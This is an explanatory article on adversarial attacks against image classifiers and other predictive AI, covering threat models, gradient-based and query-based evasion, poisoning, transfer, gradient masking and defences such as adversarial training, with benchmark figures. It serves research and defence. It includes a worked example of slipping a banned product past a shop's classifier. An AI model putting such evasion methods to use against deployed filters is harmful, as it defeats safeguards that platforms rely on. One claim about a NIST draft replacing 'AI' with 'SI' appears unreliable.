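# Adversarial attacks and red-teaming for vision, recommender and other non-language AI systems

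## Kinds of attack and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to defend against them. A program that has learned from examples to identify handbags or junk email relies on statistical regularities that usually hold, and a person who controls some of its input or training data can search for cases where they do not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the targets into generative AI, which produces text or images, and predictive AI, which assigns labels and scores. Predictive systems, such as image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors, draw less public attention but still account for most industrial use.

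### How a classifier turns numbers into a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. An image classifier puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations to produce one score for each label it can give, such as "shoe", "pen" or "kettle". It then converts the scores into probabilities and reports the most probable label. For a given image, the scores depend on the multipliers, which engineers call weights. A large network has millions of weights, too many to set by hand.

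Training sets the weights. The training program starts from arbitrary values, runs the classifier on a photograph that already has the correct label, and measures how wrong the output is with a formula called the loss function. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) gives the example of cross-entropy, which for a single photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many batches of photographs.

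An attacker can turn the same calculus round, holding the weights still and asking how the output changes when the *photograph* changes. Suppose a photograph had only three numbers, and a program separated e-cigarettes from pens by computing

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃,

where a positive total means "e-cigarette". A photograph with the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the program correctly reports an e-cigarette. The gradient of s with respect to the photograph is (2, −3, 1). An attacker can read off from it that the second number matters most and that it ought to go up. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 takes the total to −0.1, and the label changes to "pen". In a real network the gradient differs from one photograph to the next, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it, but it supplies the same information: which numbers to change, and in which direction.

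### When attackers act and what they control

The most useful way to sort attacks is by whether the attacker interferes during training or once the model is in use.

In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer writes "fr3e m0ney" so that a filter trained on the ordinary spelling lets the message through. An input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

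In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, adding or altering training data so that the model learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters that researchers designed in 2008. The spammer sends junk mail containing many words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it blocks so much genuine mail that its owner switches it off. The attack works even if none of the poisoned messages reach an inbox. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that acts only when a chosen pattern is present. It requires control both during training, to plant the rule, and during use, to present the pattern.

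Ranking manipulation means feeding a ranking system false signals so that an item rises or falls in its lists. For example, a restaurant owner might have twenty friends post five-star reviews. When the reviewers are fake accounts, the practice is called shilling. If the website trains a recommender on its reviews, the false reviews also poison its training data. If it only sorts restaurants by average rating, they distort the average, but there is no learned model to corrupt. The NIST index of attacks has no entry for ranking manipulation, though some forms of it would fit under data poisoning.

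What an attacker can do depends on more than when the attack happens. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have. They are easier to understand through an example, such as an online shop where outside sellers upload photographs and a classifier files each product under a category.

| Capability in the NIST taxonomy | What it would mean at the shop |
|---|---|
| Training data control | A seller's old photographs go into the next training set |
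| Label limit | Shop staff, not the seller, choose the labels on those photographs |
| Testing data control | A seller edits a photograph before uploading it |
| Query access | A seller uploads trial photographs and reads the resulting category |
| Model control | A supplier delivers a ready-made model with tampered weights |
| Source code control | An outsider alters a free software library that the shop uses in training |

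Unlike the other items in this list, the label limit restricts the attacker rather than adding a capability. The list includes it because it is often realistic. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" poisoning.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Suppose the shop bans e-cigarettes, and its classifier blocks any listing whose photograph it labels as an e-cigarette. An e-cigarette seller wants to get a listing past the classifier.

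In NIST's terms, the seller's goal is an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker forces the system to give outputs that serve the attacker. The alternatives are an availability breakdown, which makes the system useless or slow for everybody, and a privacy compromise, which extracts information about the training data or the model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one. This seller needs a targeted attack that produces the label "pen", because a listing filed under "kettle" would escape the ban but find no customers.

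The seller knows only the category that the shop assigns, and cannot see any probabilities, weights or training photographs. The seller can edit the photographs, but buyers must still be able to recognise the product, and the shop suspends any account that uploads more than twenty pictures a day. When researchers can express the permitted change as a number, they call it the perturbation budget and write it as ε.

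These details determine whether the attack is practical. Recent methods that work only by querying a model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At twenty uploads a day, 1,000 queries would take the seller fifty days for a single photograph. Without the limit, a script might send them all to the same classifier in an afternoon.

Changing any part of the statement gives a different attacker. If the shop retrains every month on the listings it has accepted, the seller gains some control over the training data, which makes poisoning possible. A rival shop might instead want the classifier to block so many innocent products that the staff turn it off. The claim that a classifier "resists attack" therefore means very little without a threat model.

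### White boxes, black boxes and stand-ins

Of the three parts, knowledge has the most terms. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its design, weights and training data. The NIST definition also includes knowledge of the defences. Few outsiders have this access, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. Zarras et al. treat the white-box setting as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability, but this holds only if the attacker searches well. A weak white-box attack that fails is almost no evidence that a model is secure, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that passed weak tests.

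Black-box access means that the attacker can see only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. The method of attack depends largely on how much the outputs reveal. An attacker who receives probabilities can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights, by changing a photograph slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. An attacker who receives only the final label usually starts from a heavily distorted picture that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. Grey-box access covers the wide range between white-box and black-box access, where the attacker might know the type of network but not its weights.

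The seller could also avoid querying the target at all by training a private classifier on public photographs of pens and e-cigarettes. This classifier is a surrogate model, a stand-in used to prepare an attack on a model that outsiders cannot inspect. The seller has white-box access to the surrogate, so they can alter a photograph until the surrogate classifies it as a pen, then upload it to the shop. If the shop's classifier makes the same mistake, the attack has transferred.

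An adversarial example made on one model, the surrogate, can also fool a target model that shares none of its weights. Several research groups have observed that models trained for the same task draw partly overlapping boundaries between their categories, so an image altered to cross a boundary in one model often crosses it in another. In the work that Vassilev and colleagues review, transfer depended most on how vulnerable the target was to begin with and how complex the surrogate was. Poisoned training data can transfer in the same way. An adversarial example that fools the surrogate may still fail on the target, and the attacker can't be sure until it is tried there. Attackers who can query the target often improve their chances by training the surrogate on the target's answers. Taken further, this becomes model extraction, which attackers often carry out as a step towards another attack.

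### Mistakes, noise and break-ins

Most failures of AI systems involve no attacker. The shop's classifier may label a slim silver pen an "e-cigarette" because its training photographs contained few silver pens. NIST's taxonomy excludes ordinary errors like this. But a seller who notices the error can turn it into an attack by photographing e-cigarettes so that they look like silver pens.

Natural noise, such as bad lighting or a shaky hand, differs from an attack in that nobody chooses it. If poor light moves each number in the three-number photograph up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations pushes the total below zero. An attacker who knows the gradient picks that one every time. In a photograph with many thousands of numbers, random shifts largely cancel out, while chosen shifts all add up. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy pictures and still fail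 against an attacker who changes each pixel by less than the grain did.

A conventional break-in bypasses the model. If somebody steals an employee's password and changes "e-cigarette" to "pen" in the shop's database, the classifier still labeled the item correctly. NIST leaves these attacks to older computer security taxonomies. The categories overlap somewhat, because an intruder who copies the model file gains white-box access for later use, and tampering with a software library, a conventional attack, is among the six capabilities above.

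### Where the field and its vocabulary came from

Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters. In 2004, papers by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek demonstrated adversarial examples against the filters' linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence much as the toy formula does. The first known poisoning attack followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples. Szegedy's group, which coined the term, did so against deep neural networks that classified images. Research then grew enormously, and Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

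NIST first tried to standardise the language in a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A new series replaced it in 2023. The latest final edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025 and has an error to be corrected on the page where its index of attacks begins. A draft successor with the same title, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, is open for comment until 18 December 2026. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a focus on agentic systems, which take actions on a user's behalf, and writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI".

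Everyday usage is looser than the standard. "Black box" often means a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, but it can also mean a model the attacker lacks access to, and Zarras et al. use it in both senses. A model can be a black box in one sense but not the other. Many writers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while NIST also includes direct tampering with the model. "Substitute model" means the same as "surrogate model", and "shadow model" sometimes does too.

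The term "adversarial example" causes the most trouble. Many researchers reserve it for changes too small for a person to notice. The NIST glossary defines it more broadly, as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave, and this definition fits real attackers better. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. NIST applies its definition loosely when it includes the pictures, since holding up another person's photograph is closer to plain impersonation than to altering an input. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had computed gradients.

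## Small pixel changes that fool image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses it because experiments on such small images run quickly. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3), because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

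Under the usual threat model, the attacker has white-box access and can change each of the image's 3,072 values by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Most people would struggle to see the difference without comparing the original and altered photographs side by side. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist such attacks, includes for comparison an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs and 0.0% of attacked ones.

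### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attack of this kind keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph to raise the loss. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the attacker looks for

x_adv = arg max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original photograph, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. The max norm ‖x′ − x‖∞, also called the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is 8/255.

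The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a convenient substitute. With ten categories, a cross-entropy loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct label has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine, which share more than 0.9, must be more probable. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer, because the correct label has more than half the probability. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine labels.

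Solving this problem exactly for a large network would take too long, so attack programs search for an approximate solution. An adversarial example may still exist when the search fails. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower the measured figure.

### From one step to many

The simplest search follows from a piece of school calculus. Close to the original photograph, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function:

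L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂,

where δ is the list of changes and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph. Each change appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is the largest permitted increase, +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Putting these choices together gives

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needs one gradient calculation per image. It changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that increases the classifier's error. The size of the gradient doesn't matter because the limit applies to each value separately. On images of handwritten digits, with a large limit of a quarter of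 the brightness range, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the photograph moves away from its starting point, and a full step of 8/255 may be too far. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_next = clip(x_now + α · sign(g_now)).

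The step size α might be 2/255. Clipping, or projection, moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. A colour value that starts at 120 and rises by 2 at each step reaches its limit of 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the program resets it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the value falls to 126. Attacks typically use ten or twenty steps. The version that Madry and colleagues made the standard test in 2018 starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several such points in case one search gets stuck.

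Taking several smaller steps instead of one makes the attack much more effective. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. At a budget of 16/255, the single step fooled the network on 49.2% of the photographs, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

### Two explanations for adversarial examples

Small changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose a program decides whether a CIFAR-10 photograph shows a frog by multiplying each of its 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results, with a positive total meaning "frog". An attacker raises the values that have negative weights by 8/255 and lowers those that have positive weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about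 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. A photograph that the program classified fairly confidently as a frog, with a score of 0.5, would drop to −0.46 and no longer be classified as one.

If the signs of the changes were random, the total would typically move by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less. With three values instead of 3,072, the attacker could move the total by at most 0.001. In their linear explanation, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks, despite their complicated shape, are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way and fool them. They took the success of their one-step attack as evidence. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described this explanation as generally accepted.

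Direct measurements have since provided evidence against the strong form of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of possible photographs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. If the strong form were true, a photograph and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the region boundaries exactly and found that the two lie in different regions, and that there are more boundaries along the attack's direction than along random ones. The ResNet-50 figures are also evidence against the strong form, because in a truly linear model the single step would already be the best possible attack, and ten steps could not double its success. A weaker version is consistent with both findings, because small contributions can still add up if the slopes in neighbouring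 regions roughly agree.

The linear explanation also leaves open why a network learns the weights it does, and why networks with different weights often share a weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns, which it calls non-robust features, that predict the correct label but that people do not notice or use. Because training rewards only accuracy, a classifier learns these patterns as well as the visible ones. They are faint enough that a small change to the image can reverse them.

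"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool classifiers contain patterns useful for recognizing real images. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label. A photograph of a dog might be stored as "cat", for example, though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The only useful information in the training set lay in the small alterations, so they must have carried patterns that occur in real photographs of the labelled classes. In a second experiment, the researchers removed most non-robust features, which are patterns that help classification but that small pixel changes can disrupt. Ordinary training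 on the resulting images produced a fairly robust classifier.

More recent support comes from privacy research. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) pushed a face-recognition network towards non-robust features. The success rate of attacks that tried to reconstruct recognisable faces from the network fell from 84% to 6.5%, while the network still recognised faces accurately. So a classifier can work while relying largely on patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. An experiment on faces cannot show how much of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's weakness comes from such patterns.

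The two accounts are compatible, since the linear one describes how thousands of tiny changes combine and the other describes the patterns they imitate. They differ mainly over the cause of the weakness. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, much of the cause is in the data and the goal of training. That would explain why attacks transfer between networks, because two networks that learn from the same photographs pick up the same faint patterns. A defence would then have to change what training rewards.

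### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who sees only a classifier's probabilities can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time, but this is slow. For a photograph with 3,072 colour values, each gradient estimate takes 3,073 queries, one for each value and one for the unaltered photograph, so ten steps take more than 30,000.

Random search needs far fewer queries. The Square Attack picks a small square at a random position in the photograph, changes its colours by the maximum amount allowed, and keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the others. Each trial takes one query. A square is a better guess than scattered dots because neighbouring pixels tend to influence an image network together.

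Transfer attacks need no queries, but they are far less dependable. Wang and colleagues took images that had fooled their ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. Images from ten-step attacks fooled VGG-16, an older network of broadly similar design, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, 7.5% of the time. The cruder one-step attack did better, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer 11.9%. The longer search seems to exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks do not share. Attackers can counter this by smoothing the search, averaging the gradient over several nearby points and carrying part of each step's direction into the next. This method fooled the ResNet-50 every time, VGG-16 on 84.7% of the images and the transformer on 25.2%. All these figures are for a budget of 16/255, twice the one used for CIFAR-10.

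### Defences that hide the gradient

A defender might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten before passing the image to the classifier. Values of 123 and 124 both become 120, so this small change doesn't affect the output, and the gradient is zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so it leaves every photograph unchanged and the attack appears to fail. But the classifier is hardly any safer, because larger changes can still get through. Adding 8 to 123 gives 131, which rounds to 130, so the classifier receives a change of 10 instead of 8.

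Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. It misleads testers because a failed attack makes the defence look strong. Randomness can have the same effect, as can long chains of calculation in which the gradient vanishes. To get around rounding, an attacker can run the classifier with the rounding in place but calculate the gradient as if it were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed this technique in 2018 and called it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

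An adaptive attack is designed to exploit the way a particular defence works. After 2018, many researchers who proposed new defences began to report adaptive attacks on them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors defeated all thirteen such defences they examined. The defences' inventors had tried to break their own work, but often with attacks that were too complicated or missed the part of the defence that mattered. Testing a defence properly took days or weeks of skilled work, which is one reason researchers wanted an automatic check and, more recently, AI agents that attack defences.

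Most researchers adopted AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, as their robustness check. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken one by choosing a bad step size. A photograph counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it.

The first part is APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. It maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which can stop providing a useful gradient when the gaps between a classifier's scores are large. For example, if the three highest scores are 5 for the correct label, then 3 and 1, multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but brings the correct label's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

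The next part therefore runs APGD with another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(score of the correct label − best score among the others) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5. It is the same for scores of 500, 300 and 100, so inflating the scores no longer hides a classifier's weaknesses. In the standard version, this part of the attack targets each of the nine wrong labels in turn.

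The third part, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change that alters the label, then checks whether that change fits the budget. The last part, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so if it succeeds where the others failed, the tester has good reason to suspect gradient masking.

When a model does not mask gradients, the later attacks in the suite often add little. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the full suite fooled its models only on photographs where APGD had already succeeded, and takes this as a sign that the models do not mask gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from its tests as too weak to affect the results.

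Because a fixed test can still miss weaknesses, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found alongside AutoAttack's figure. Three of its entries add a component meant to improve an already robust classifier.

| Addition to a robust classifier | Robust accuracy before | After, by AutoAttack | After, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
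| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three defences showed a gain in robustness under AutoAttack but a loss under a more specific attack. For the two MeanSparse models, that attack was BPDA. For the third defence, testers transferred adversarial examples made on the original classifier. Other published defences could be broken without a specialised attack. Four of them have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, though all have at least 89% accuracy on unaltered photographs.

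### Training on attacked photographs

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Its goal is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst photograph the attacker can produce. In practice, the program takes a batch of photographs, runs PGD on them against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Each adjustment changes the weights, so the next batch needs new adversarial examples. A classifier trained this way relies little on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, which is the change needed under the non-robust-features account.

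Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as long per batch as ordinary training, because each step adds a gradient calculation to the one that training already needs. Using a single step saves most of that time but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier suddenly learns to defeat the one-step attack and loses its resistance to stronger ones. The fast method examined in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* collapsed this way in half its runs at a perturbation limit of 8/255. After its designers added a safeguard, all four runs avoided this collapse, with a robust accuracy of 50.45% on a small network. Under a second set of attacks, they came within 0.1 points of conventional multi-step training.

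Defences against these attacks also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most papers on robust classifiers do not report how well the same network would do without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust classifiers were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, or 7.92 points counting only exact matches. The typical ordinary network scored 96%, so the defence nearly triples mistakes, from about 4 in 100 photographs to about 12. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average loss was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for exact matches.

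Newer robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered photographs and 69.71% of adversarially altered ones. For an online shop that sees few attacks and millions of honest uploads, losing even two or three points of accuracy on unaltered images might still outweigh the benefit of robustness.

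### Guarantees instead of tests

Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, but proving that a given photograph is safe takes a certified defence. One method passes ranges of values through the network. If every colour value can lie anywhere within the attack budget, simple arithmetic bounds each intermediate result and finally each label's score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no attack within the budget can succeed. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with such a proof. At a budget of 8/255, the proof covers 32.24% of the test photographs, and the model labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. It labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, because networks that are easy to bound tend to be poor classifiers.

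Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and p is more than half, then no change shorter than

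R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the one that statisticians use to turn a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Length here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker who shifts the photograph also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the new cloud keeps most of the copies that were classified as the winning class. In the worst case, a shift of length d lowers that class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

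For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.32, which covers a change of 81 steps out of 255 to a single colour value. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the radius covers only about 1.5 steps per value, whereas changing every value by 8 steps produces a change of length 1.74. More samples would not raise the radius that far. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Heavier noise enlarges the radius but also makes the photographs harder to recognise. Smoothing is therefore well suited to a different threat model, in which the total size of the attacker's change is limited.

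### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for them. These are its leading entries on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with two older entries for comparison.

| Classifier | Unaltered photographs | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 73.10% |
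| WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Madry and colleagues' network (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust model, but only because *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack's scores rather than the adaptive result. Much of the improvement since 2018 came from larger networks and synthetic training images, which image generators can supply in any quantity, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

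As of July 2026, according to Bunzel, the newest model on the board dated from 2024. Either progress at this budget has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting, and we can't tell which from the board alone. A perfect score may be impossible anyway. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work on ever larger networks and synthetic datasets in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. Changing each pixel value by 8 steps can be enough to make a blurry deer look like a blurry horse in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph.

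A ranking at 8/255 also covers only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. If one classifier's nearest adversarial versions of three photographs are 3, 9 and 20 steps away, its robust accuracy is two thirds at a budget of 8 and one third at a budget of 12. Another classifier with the same score at 8 might fall to zero at 10. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for measuring the whole curve. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each photograph. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of photographs that need a change larger than that budget.

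No single attack finds the smallest change every time, so the group combined several. Their program has a fixed number of queries per photograph (4,000, 8,000 or 12,000) and gives each batch to the attack that improves the estimate most per query. They built the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. Across all perturbation sizes, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under the max norm and on 12 under the ℓ2 norm. At the standard max-norm limits, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The leaderboard's numbers are therefore reliable at the standard limits, but its ranking depends heavily on the limit chosen. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five places or more as the limit varied. The combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, so they could still overestimate the robustness of a classifier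 that masks its gradients.

Robustness also depends heavily on how the permitted change is limited. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the study had a robust accuracy of about 66.5% when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, a limit on the max norm. Its robust accuracy was 7.8% when the limit applied instead to the sum of all changes and was large enough to turn four black pixels white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a similar result for attackers who can recolour a few pixels freely. The accuracy of a small network trained to resist max-norm attacks fell to 5.0% when 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels could change.

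### Whether robust classifiers see as people do

Resistance to tiny changes might mean that a classifier processes images more as people do. Some earlier evidence supported this idea. When an ordinary and a robust classifier labelled a CIFAR-10 image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four strong ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. All four had been trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

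The four classifiers matched individual answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Their average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers behind each picture always disagree and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. One classifier could still have scored well above the others, but none did. According to the group's simulations, a model that categorised as people do would have scored about 86%, lowering the others' scores. The pictures were still meaningful to people, since the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

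A test on 17 other robust models avoids this complication because none of them were used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. These results are compatible with the models' leaderboard scores, because adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers in a small neighbourhood around each real photograph and puts almost no constraint on its boundaries elsewhere.

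### Whether tiny changes matter to real attackers

Real attackers seldom limit themselves to changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs it to remain useful to human viewers, but will usually accept obvious edits. Cropping a picture or adding an image filter or overlay is easier than calculating gradients, and the changes far exceed that limit. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an attack that shifts the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping their brightness. The objects remain easy to recognise, but the networks' accuracy falls below 10%.

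Their own experiments used larger photographs overlaid with coloured geometric shapes. Six people still recognised more than 93% of the objects at every strength of overlay, while most of the classifiers tested became markedly less accurate, often starting with the weakest overlay. Training on such overlays helped, and the benefit extended to new arrangements of shapes but not to new colours. A defender who gives up eight percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images to resist pixel changes of 8/255 may be protecting against an attack that nobody was going to try.

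The usual reply is that the small budget is a minimum test. An attacker who can make large changes to an image file can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails at 8/255 also fails against the stronger attacker. Passing shows only that the classifier resists changes within that budget. A small budget is also easy to state exactly, leaves little doubt that the picture still shows a frog, and lets researchers compare defences from year to year. The RobustBench FAQ adds that robust models have proved useful for other purposes, such as adapting a network to new tasks or interpreting what it has learned, and cites work in which they also resisted kinds of change they had not met in training. The 20-pixel attack shows that this last benefit can be very limited.

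The reply about a minimum test therefore holds for attackers who can find the right colour values and set them exactly. Finding them is much harder without the model's weights or many queries, as the 7.5% transfer rate to the vision transformer suggests. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object cannot set exact values, because distance, light and the camera affect the values that reach the classifier.

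## Stickers on road signs and the cars that read them

Printing, changing daylight and the camera on a moving car can all affect how the colours of a sticker on a road sign are recorded, and the camera records the sign many times as the car approaches. Experiments since 2017 have shown that printed attacks can still work. When researchers tried them on commercial cars, the attacks succeeded much less often than expected, probably partly because of factors outside the model that recognises the signs.

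### Why printed pixel changes disappear

An attack with a budget of 8/255 relies on thousands of small pixel changes, each in the right direction. Printing loses many of them, because printers cannot reproduce every colour and may print two similar shades as the same one. A passing cloud or the camera's automatic exposure can then shift every pixel value by far more than 8 steps.

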